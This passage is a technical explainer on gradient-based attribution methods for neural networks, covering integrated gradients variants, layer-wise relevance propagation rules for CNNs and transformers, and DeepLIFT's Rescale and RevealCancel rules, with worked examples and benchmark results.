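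Expected gradients can be estimated by random sampling instead of computing a full integral for every baseline. Each sample takes a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, then multiplies each feature's slope at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The estimate is the average of many samples, since a single one is inaccurate and generally doesn't satisfy completeness. Hesse and colleagues tested this on health survey data, with networks that predicted whether a person would be alive ten years later. The training penalised attributions that were spread over many features, so better attributions should have led to better predictions. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match the result from a network without biases, where a single gradient gives exact attributions, and did slightly better with more.

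### Other paths and the uniqueness theorems

The path from baseline to input need not be straight. For the product function, suppose x1 first rises from 0 to 2, and then x2 rises from 0 to 1. The output stays at zero during the first stage and rises by 2 during the second, so the attributions are (0, 2). In the opposite order they are (2, 0). Every path satisfies completeness, by the same proof as before, so we can't use completeness to choose among them.

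Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims to justify the straight line. The first was that only path methods satisfy four axioms: completeness, zero attribution for inputs that the function ignores, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions), and identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. The second was that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later papers found counterexamples to both claims. The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. A method could therefore satisfy the axiom by following the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others.

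Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument with further axioms. One requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for ignored inputs are those that average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. This family includes integrated gradients and the Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the features one at a time from baseline to input.

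Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions for both worked functions, (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they differ, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

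It takes stronger axioms to single out integrated gradients. One characterisation considers only methods that use a single path. It requires them to treat interchangeable features equally and to give the same attributions whatever the units, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius. Another requires attributions with a zero baseline to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. The saturating network's output depends only on that sum, and its attributions of 0.75 and 0.25 are in the same ratio as its inputs of 1.5 and 0.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems more natural for sharing profits among investors than for explaining networks. They doubt there is a single best attribution method, and see the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable. All of the theorems take the baseline as given, so they don't help in choosing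 it.

### Noisy slopes along the path

Averaging many slopes cancels some of the fluctuations that make saliency maps noisy, but maps of integrated gradients still tend to look speckled. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each pixel's slope times its change from baseline to input. Where the output is flat along the line, this sum is zero, but individual pixels can still have large positive and negative products that cancel. The attributions can therefore add up to the correct total even if they are individually noisy, so checking completeness won't reveal the noise.

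Kim and colleagues blame the straight path, which introduces an image's coarse shapes and finest details at the same rate. Their method, spectral integrated gradients, uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. The path adds the largest patterns first, with some overlap to keep it smooth. In photographs, these usually correspond to broad shapes. Completeness holds because the path still runs from the baseline to the input.

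They tested the spectral method on three image datasets with three networks, and it had the best DiffID score in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.10 for gradient times input. In another test, they removed the top-ranked half of the pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to about 30% with the spectral method, lower than with any competing method, which suggests that it had found more of the useful pixels. It took about 16% longer to run than integrated gradients.

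The spectral method's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. In the comparison on 500 photographs, it led integrated gradients by 0.19 with a zero image but by only 0.01 with a blurred copy. A blurred copy already contains the broad shapes, so it may provide much of the new path's benefit. Not every coarse-to-fine path improves on integrated gradients. One that added frequencies from low to high averaged 0.27 over the nine combinations, slightly below plain integrated gradients. In a small trial on text, the spectral method came close to integrated gradients only when its settings made the path almost straight.

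Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path and change how each step's output change is divided. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes at a point, feature i receives the share

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

of the change in output at that step. The shares always sum to 1, so completeness holds. A flat stretch has no change to divide and therefore adds nothing, however noisy its slopes. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the shares favour steep slopes, and a very high temperature makes them all equal.

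This formula drops the sign of the slope and the multiplication by the input. On the saturating network, the two slopes are always equal, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5) at any temperature, although x1 rose three times as far as x2. The formula also gives credit to features the network ignores, because a slope of zero still gets a positive share. If the saturating network had a third, unused input, that input would receive 0.26 of the output at τ = 3, the temperature Myana and colleagues recommend.

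They compared the method with five others on six ImageNet classifiers, using 200 steps and a black baseline. When they added or removed pixels in order of attribution, its average lead over the next-best method was only 0.44%. On ResNet101, it scored 0.489 for adding pixels, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients and 0.492 for IDGI, an earlier method whose shares are proportional to the squared slopes. Its lead was larger, at 28%, when they measured overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the object. But overlap is a good measure only if the network relies on the object, and Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out that a classifier may legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

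The most striking result is that when Myana and colleagues added small random changes to the images, their attributions changed about 55 times less than those of the next-best method, averaged over three measures. Two of these measures, as the paper defines them, use the absolute difference between maps, which favours a method that spreads the output thinly over all the pixels. On the third, which divides by the size of the map, the improvement ranged from 1.4 to about 13 times. A high temperature also makes attributions stable whatever the network does, because it gives the pixels nearly equal shares, which can't change much.

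## Layer-wise relevance propagation: replacing the slope by a ratio

Integrated gradients requires tens or hundreds of backward passes to average the slopes, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires only one. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and continues down to the input features. Bach, Binder and colleagues designed it to work without derivatives (*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, 2015). They even applied it to image classifiers that have no gradient because their rule for counting visual patterns jumps abruptly.

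In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule reduces to gradient times input. The two methods give different results when the network uses other activation functions, or when LRP uses rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately or rules that researchers later added for language models.

### Dividing the output backwards

Neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where the aᵢ are the values of the neurons below, the wᵢⱼ are weights and bⱼ is the bias. Its own value is aⱼ = g(zⱼ), where g is an activation function. In the first layer, the aᵢ are the input features.

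After a forward pass, LRP gives the output neuron a relevance of f(x) and works backwards. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ down in proportion to the contributions aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, and each neuron below adds up what it receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron without a bias receives contributions of 3, 1 and -1, which sum to 3, and its relevance is also 3. The three inputs then get relevances of 3, 1 and -1. The last is negative because that input reduced the sum.

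A neuron's bias receives the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance. Without biases, the relevances in every layer sum to f(x), which Bach and colleagues call conservation. They define LRP by this constraint rather than by a single formula, but note that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Splitting the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, for example, would give the three inputs 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. These also sum to 3, but they no longer show the sign of the third contribution.

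Dividing by zⱼ causes trouble when zⱼ is close to zero, because the shares can become very large. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 0.25, a neuron with zⱼ = 0.25 passes on half of what it otherwise would, while one with zⱼ = 4.75 passes on 95%. A large ε therefore suppresses the relevance passed on by weakly active neurons. The results below assume that ε is small enough to ignore.

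The first example is the point (0.5, 0.25) in the saturating network, where the ReLU is still on. The output of 0.75 is the sum of 1 from the outer bias and -0.25 from the ReLU neuron, and each contribution is also that term's relevance. The neuron's argument of 0.25 is the sum of -0.5 from x1, -0.25 from x2 and 1 from the inner bias. Dividing these by 0.25 gives fractions of -2, -1 and 4, and multiplying the fractions by the neuron's relevance of -0.25 gives relevances of 0.5 for x1, 0.25 for x2 and -1 for the inner bias. The relevances of the two biases cancel, so those of the inputs sum to the full output of 0.75.

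At the usual input, (1.5, 0.5), the ReLU is off, so it has no relevance to pass down. The inputs get relevances of (0, 0), and the outer bias gets the whole output of 1, as in the full gradient. In any ReLU network, the relevance a bias absorbs equals the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias.

### Why the rule is a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule multiplies the input by a modified gradient that replaces the slope of each activation function, g′(z), with the ratio of its output to its argument, g(z)/z.

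The proof is short if we follow the relevance per unit of a neuron's value, mⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. Substituting mⱼ·aⱼ for Rⱼ in the redistribution rule gives

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · mⱼ

Dividing both sides by aᵢ, and writing g(zⱼ) for aⱼ, gives

mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (g(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · mⱼ

For comparison, the chain rule computes the ordinary gradient as

∂f/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g′(zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The two formulas differ only in the factor for the activation. They also start from the same number, since the output's relevance is f(x), which makes m equal to 1 there, and the slope of the output with respect to itself is 1. So by the time the backward pass reaches the input, m is the gradient with every slope replaced by a ratio, and the attribution of feature i is xᵢ·mᵢ. (If aᵢ is zero, Rᵢ is zero too, and the formula for mᵢ still holds.)

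For ReLU, the replacement has no effect. The ratio is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative, the same as the slope in each case. Epsilon-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network, as Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown in 2016.

The proof also makes the method easy to program. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Ancona and colleagues replace the slope of the activation function with a function a few lines long, then run ordinary backpropagation.

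### Activations other than ReLU

With other activation functions, the ratio and the slope can be far apart:

| Activation function | Argument z | Ratio g(z)/z | Slope g′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| SiLU | -1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | -0.01 | -49.8 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

Tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero and levels off at 1 and -1. At z = 2 its value is 0.96, but it is nearly flat, with a slope of only 0.07. For a network of one tanh neuron with input 2, gradient times input therefore gives 2·0.07 = 0.14. Epsilon-LRP replaces the slope with the ratio 0.96/2 = 0.48 and gives 2·0.48 = 0.96, the whole output. The ratio helps here because tanh(0) is 0, which makes it the average slope between 0 and z, including the steep part of the curve near 0. Integrated gradients averages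 slopes in a similar way for a whole network.

The sigmoid has a similar shape but runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Dividing about 0.5 by an argument close to zero gives a huge number whose sign flips as the argument crosses zero, so the ratio is no longer an average slope. When Ancona and colleagues explained digit classifiers with four different activation functions, epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for the sigmoid and softplus networks, and the scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected these huge ratios were the cause. Bach and colleagues had justified their rule for tanh and ReLU by noting that both are zero at zero.

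SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, also passes this test. It multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, so its ratio is the sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Separating positive and negative contributions

Bach and colleagues offered a second way to avoid small denominators, which doesn't lose relevance to a constant. The alpha-beta rule adds up the positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of later papers, it is

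Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ - β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α - β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, the plus sign keeps only positive contributions and the minus sign only negative ones, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their sums. (Bach and colleagues write α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) Users choose α and β to control how much weight negative evidence gets. For the neuron with a relevance of 3, the common settings give:

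| Rule | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 3 | 1 | -1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | -3 |

Each row sums to 3, so all three rules conserve relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the opposing input gets zero relevance, and if the output score is positive, the whole map has no negative values. Deng and colleagues treat Deep Taylor decomposition as this special case. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs with negative contributions together always get -1 times the neuron's relevance, however small those contributions are. If the third contribution were -0.01 instead of -1, and the neuron's relevance equaled its sum of 3.99, the third input would get -3.99.

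These rules don't fit Ancona and colleagues' formula, which keeps the network's weights and changes only one factor per activation. Such a factor scales all of a neuron's inputs equally. But in the α = 1 row, the first two entries are 0.75 times their values in the epsilon row and the third is zero, while in the α = 2 row the three entries are 1.5, 1.5 and 3 times their epsilon values. The rules in effect give the neuron different weights, and α = 1 removes every connection that opposes the neuron's activity. Software can still compute the α = 1 result with a gradient, but only by rewriting the weighted sums.

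### When the map no longer depends on the class

Removing the negative connections can make the explanations for different classes nearly the same, a serious side effect that Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced to the multiplication of non-negative numbers. In a network with two neurons in each layer, for example, each neuron might pass 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 25% to the other one. Relevance for the class "cat" starts in the first neuron, as (1, 0), and relevance for "dog" starts in the second, as (0, 1). One layer down, the relevances are (0.75, 0.25) for cat and (0.25, 0.75) for dog. After five layers they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), so the two explanations are almost indistinguishable.

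Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, where the network decides between classes, can then change only the scale of the map, and scale disappears when software normalises the map for display. The epsilon rule avoids this because gradients contain negative numbers, which can keep different vectors pointing in different directions.

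The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so they measured what happens in real networks. They sent two random relevance vectors backwards from the final layer and compared the directions in which the vectors arrived. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network (1 means identical directions). The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although it has negative terms. Large values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. PatternAttribution, which was unaffected by shifts of the input, converged too.

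The effect was visible in the maps for a photograph explained with VGG-16, where the α = 1 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Across 200 images, the converging methods gave almost the same map for the correct class and for a random one, with a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Randomizing the later layers' weights also left the converging methods' maps almost unchanged. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because the standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture, which gave people little reason to explain a second class.

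LRP's supporters had already proposed using different rules in different layers to address the lack of class sensitivity. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the epsilon rule to the final, fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers, and reported maps that depended more on the class. Sixt and colleagues tested this combination and found that it only partly worked. On VGG-16, the final layers could make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but they couldn't change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged.

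*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more sympathetically, arguing that they represent the input information that the network used and are not scores for the inputs. It also notes that people have used these methods successfully to detect spurious correlations. This is a reasonable defence for someone checking whether a classifier relies on the animal or on a watermark, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the flaw may matter little in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are enough.

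LRP's developers still prefer other rules to epsilon for convolutional layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Samek, one of LRP's original developers, cites several comparisons that support this preference. For language models, the paper uses the epsilon rule, which does not have the convergence problem.

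### Rules for transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network also computes the weights from the tokens, so an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which also depends on the input. LRP's original rules don't cover either operation, and gradient times input handles both badly.

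The product function shows the problem with attention, because gradient times input gives (2, 2) for an output of 2. Normalisation causes the opposite error. For example, a layer might subtract the mean from two numbers and divide by their standard deviation. For the inputs 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first output is 1. Small changes in the inputs don't affect this output, because the larger of two numbers is always exactly one standard deviation above their mean. The output is therefore saturated even without a ReLU, so its slopes are zero and gradient times input gives (0, 0).

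For normalisation, Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 treating the standard deviation as a constant. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output is half the difference between the inputs. Its slopes are 0.5 and -0.5, and the attributions are 1.5 and -0.5, which sum to the output of 1.

They treated the attention weights as constants too, so that all the relevance goes to the information a token passes on and none to the weight it receives. If x1 in the product function is the weight, the attributions are (0, 2). Integrated gradients would give the same result on a path that raises x1 first. The drawback is that the attributions don't show why the network attended to one token and not another.

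AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The product function then gets (1, 1), as with integrated gradients. Half of the relevance now goes to the attention weights, and AttnLRP has to pass it back through the softmax that produced them. It does this with gradient times input for that layer alone:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (rᵢ - sᵢ · Σⱼ rⱼ)

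where xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ the matching output and rᵢ that output's relevance. This step breaks conservation. If all the inputs are zero, they all get zero relevance, although the softmax still outputs equal positive weights. Arras and colleagues regard this as acceptable because the softmax then behaves as if it had a bias, and biases absorb relevance in LRP anyway.

Arras and colleagues prove that both versions are gradient times input on a slightly rewritten network. The rewritten network computes the same outputs, but the programmer marks some quantities as constants, which the backward pass then ignores:

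- An activation g(z) becomes z multiplied by the constant g(z)/z. Its slope is now the ratio, as in Ancona and colleagues' proof.
- A normalisation layer keeps its formula, with the standard deviation marked as a constant.
- A product, in AttnLRP, becomes half the product plus a constant equal to the other half. This halves the slopes. For the product function they fall from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1), and multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives (1, 1).

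Linear layers need no change. The backward pass no longer divides by zⱼ, so it doesn't need an ε there. On two graphics cards, this version of AttnLRP ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original software on a small BERT model and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model.

### A test on subjects and verbs

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject-verb agreement, a task where they could say in advance which words should matter. In "the labels on the box are", the verb is plural because of "labels", while "box" is a distraction. Their dataset has about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four distracting nouns between subject and verb, all with the opposite grammatical number to the subject. The models scored the correct verb form higher in 92% to 97% of sentences. For these sentences, the researchers used each method to explain the difference between the scores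 of the two verb forms.

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" means the size of the gradient for each token, not multiplied by the input. ALTI-Logit is another attribution method, which divides the score among layers and tokens by following the attention layers. It did not cover BERT.

| Model | Random scores | Gradient | Gradient times input | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
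|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 8.0 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 | – |
| BERT large | 8.0 | 55.5 | 21.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 | – |
| GPT-2 small | 27.7 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 57.9 | 32.1 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.1 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 |

Gradient times input, LRP and AttnLRP all multiply by the input, so the gaps between them come from the slopes. On GPT-2 small, ordinary slopes did no better than random scores, and on Llama 3.2 1B, replacing them raised the result from 36.5% to 88.4%. The replacement changes activations, normalisation and attention together, so the test doesn't separate their effects. The plain gradient column doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying by the input either, because its scores are magnitudes, which are never negative, while gradient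 times input adds up signed products that can cancel within a token.

LRP and AttnLRP handle attention differently. Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. They could not explain why, since the models have mostly similar components. They left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because both have settings, such as the baseline, that a user can't tune without knowing the right answer.

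The test also assumes that a model which picks the correct verb does so because of the subject. That is plausible with so many distracting nouns, but even the best method placed only about 41% of its positive relevance on the subject. The rest may be error or may reflect other words that the model used. The results also depend heavily on marking the right subject. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small for how high it ranked the subject. With the correct subjects, it scored 0.81.

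## DeepLIFT: replacing the slope by a difference quotient

The epsilon rule replaces an activation's slope with g(z)/z, where the neuron's output g(z) and argument z are both measured from zero. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) measures them from their values at the baseline. It is therefore sensitive to the choice of baseline, like integrated gradients, but it needs only one backward pass.

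### The reference pass and the Rescale rule

Shrikumar and colleagues run the network forwards twice, once on the baseline x0 and once on the input x, and store every neuron's argument and value both times. The method then works backwards from the change in the output, f(x) - f(x0). At each activation function g, it replaces the slope with a difference quotient, the change in the activation's output divided by the change in its argument:

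(g(z) - g(z0)) / (z - z0)

Here z is the neuron's argument at the input and z0 is its argument at the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call this substitution the Rescale rule. If z and z0 are almost equal, the division becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope instead.

In the saturating network, the ReLU's argument falls from 1 at the baseline to -1 at the input, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The difference quotient is (-1)/(-2) = 0.5, although the slope at the input is 0. The factors on either side of the ReLU are both -1, so each input has a multiplier of 0.5. Multiplying this by each input's distance from the baseline gives 1.5·0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25, which are equal to the integrated gradients.

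The quotient also removes sudden jumps in the attribution. For a single neuron ReLU(x - 10) with a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.1. DeepLIFT gives 0 and 0.1 at the same points.

### Why the rule is a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues prove that the Rescale rule multiplies the distance from the baseline by a gradient in which difference quotients replace the activation slopes. The proof follows the one for the epsilon rule, with changes in place of values. Write Δ for a change from baseline to input, and Cⱼ for the part of the output's change that DeepLIFT attributes to neuron j. The neuron divides Cⱼ among its inputs according to how much each one changed its argument:

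Cᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ·Δaᵢ / Δzⱼ) · Cⱼ

Now let mⱼ = Cⱼ/Δaⱼ, the contribution per unit of change. Substituting mⱼ·Δaⱼ for Cⱼ and dividing both sides by Δaᵢ gives

mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ) · mⱼ

This is the chain rule for gradients with the slope g′(zⱼ) replaced by Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ. The output's contribution is its own change, so m is 1 there, as it is for the gradient. The attribution of input feature i is (xᵢ - x0ᵢ)·mᵢ.

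Completeness follows from the first formula. A bias has the same value in both forward passes, so it cancels out of Δzⱼ. This leaves Δzⱼ equal to the sum of the terms wᵢⱼ·Δaᵢ, so the fractions for each neuron add up to 1 and no part of the output's change goes to the biases. Under the epsilon rule, by contrast, the outer bias of the saturating network received the whole output.

The two rules agree when every neuron's argument and value are zero at the baseline, because the quotient is then g(z)/z. Ancona and colleagues show that this condition holds if the baseline input is zero, the network has no biases, and every activation function maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do. If the activations are also all ReLUs, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same result as the two rules.

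The sigmoid, which does not pass through the origin, shows why the third condition matters. At an argument of 0.01, the epsilon rule's ratio was 50.2, but the difference quotient from a reference argument of 0 is 0.25, almost equal to the slope.

Attributions that satisfy completeness can still mislead if f is a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the sigmoid of x1 + x2 with a zero baseline, where the output starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5. At (50, 0), x1 gets the whole 0.5. At (100, 100), each input gets 0.25, so the attribution of x1 halves although its value doubles. They too therefore prefer to explain the score before the sigmoid or softmax.

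### Average slopes and the chain rule

For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, such as the saturating network, DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients. Each hidden neuron's argument changes at a constant rate along the straight line from baseline to input, so the neuron's difference quotient equals its average slope along that line.

With more layers, the gradient contains products of slopes. Integrated gradients computes the product at each point on the line and then averages these products, while DeepLIFT multiplies quotients that each summarise the whole change. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. For example, if two slopes are both 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, their product averages 0.5, but the product of their averages is 0.25.

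In a single chain of one-input functions, difference quotients multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel. The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues use to show that the chain rule fails for these quotients describes this case, so its two sides are actually equal. The discrepancy appears when a function combines several inputs and the method has to divide a change among them. It shrinks as the input approaches the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods coincide in that limit.

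Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation to integrated gradients in most of their tests, but not in networks that multiply internal values. Their counterexample is

ReLU(x1 - 1) · ReLU(x2)

At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, both factors are 1, so the output is 1. The first ReLU's argument rises from -1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its quotient is 0.5. The second ReLU's quotient is 1. The Rescale rule covers only functions of one input, so Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary slopes of the multiplication, which are both 1 here. The attributions are 2·0.5·1 = 1 and 1·1·1 = 1. They sum to 2, twice the output, so DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness here.

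Integrated gradients follows the line (2t, t). The first ReLU switches on at t = 0.5, and from there the slope is t for x1 and 2t - 1 for x2. Their averages over the whole line are 0.375 and 0.25, so the attributions are 2·0.375 = 0.75 for x1 and 1·0.25 = 0.25 for x2.

A separate rule for products can restore completeness. If each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and at the input, both multipliers are 0.5 and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). These sum to 1 but still differ from integrated gradients. They differ because the first ReLU is on only in the second half of the line, where x2 averages 0.75, while the rule for products uses x2's average over the whole line, which is 0.5.

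Recent descendants of DeepLIFT treat each operation separately in this way. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for a family of image classifiers, uses the Rescale rule for activation functions that take one input. It requires every operation's attributions to sum to the change in that operation's output, so the attributions for the whole network sum to the change in the network's output. *DeltaTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It runs the model twice, derives a slope for each operation from the operation's formula and the two runs, and combines the slopes in one backward pass.

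### Evidence that cancels inside a neuron

A neuron with one large positive contribution and one large negative contribution may change very little, and the Rescale rule looks only at the net change. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(i1, i2) = i1 - ReLU(i1 - i2)

At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the ReLU's argument and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the quotient is 1. Through the ReLU, i1 contributes 2 and i2 contributes -1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, so i1 gets 2 - 2 = 0 and i2 gets 0 - (-1) = 1. For this function, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both attribute the whole output to the smaller input, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0.

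The RevealCancel rule, also by Shrikumar and colleagues, treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron as two groups. It measures the effect of adding each group on its own and after the other, then averages the two effects. For the ReLU in this example:

- The positive group raises the argument by 2. Added first, it takes the output from 0 to 2. Added after the negative group, it takes the argument from -1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1. The average effect is 1.5.
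- The negative group lowers the argument by 1. Added first, it has no effect, because the ReLU stays at 0. Added second, it lowers the output from 2 to 1. The average effect is -0.5.

Subtracting these from i1 gives contributions of 2 - 1.5 = 0.5 for i1 and 0.5 for i2. In effect, RevealCancel computes a two-player Shapley value inside each neuron, which requires a few extra evaluations of the activation function. When all contributions have the same sign, as in the saturating network, it gives the same result as Rescale.

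Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on an MNIST digit classifier by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They ranked the pixels by their score for the original digit minus their score for the target. Erasing the pixels ranked highest with RevealCancel shifted the network's output further towards the target than using any competing method's ranking, and substituting the Rescale rule in various layers made the result worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably came from separating positive and negative contributions, not from the difference quotient.

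RevealCancel can also pick up noise. The neuron ReLU(x1 - x2 - 2) is off at both (0, 0) and (3, 2), so Rescale gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and -0.5, because x1 alone would have switched the neuron on. If the threshold of 2 is meant to filter out weak signals, these scores are unwanted. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a DNA task where the network had to detect two patterns together. They got the cleanest results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect single patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines them. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale in every layer both sometimes missed one of the patterns.

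*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang et al., 2025) studies the case where the cancellation is complete. Its example is a neuron for heart attack risk, ReLU(0.9·x1 - x2), where x1 stands for chest pain and x2 for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is -0.1 and its output is 0. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale all give both symptoms an attribution of 0, although x1 alone would give an output of 0.9.

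RevealCancel gives 0.45 and -0.45. Dejl and colleagues argue that RevealCancel understates conflicts, and their own method, CAFE, gives 0.9 and -0.9 at its most sensitive setting. It's debatable whether 0.45 is an error, because it is the exact Shapley value for this neuron. It averages a symptom's effect over cases with and without the other symptom, while 0.9 is the full effect that the other symptom cancelled.

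They estimate that 49% of neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) and 30% in their transformers for tabular data take part in such conflicts. They count inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which is a rough proxy because a neuron whose contributions are all negative is inactive without any conflict, and an active neuron can have a partial conflict.

The practical benefit of exposing conflicts varied. Dejl and colleagues measured how badly each method's scores predicted the effect of changing the inputs. For smaller changes on a home-loan dataset, CAFE's intermediate setting had an error of 11.89, compared with 13.81 for Rescale. On a dataset of adult incomes, the errors were almost equal, at 27.549 for CAFE and 27.578 for Rescale. The comparison did not include RevealCancel.

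### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT for a different reason. It breaks implementation invariance, their axiom that networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all satisfy this axiom, because none of them depends on how the network implements its function.

To show that DeepLIFT does not, Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that differ only in where they subtract 1:

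Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2))

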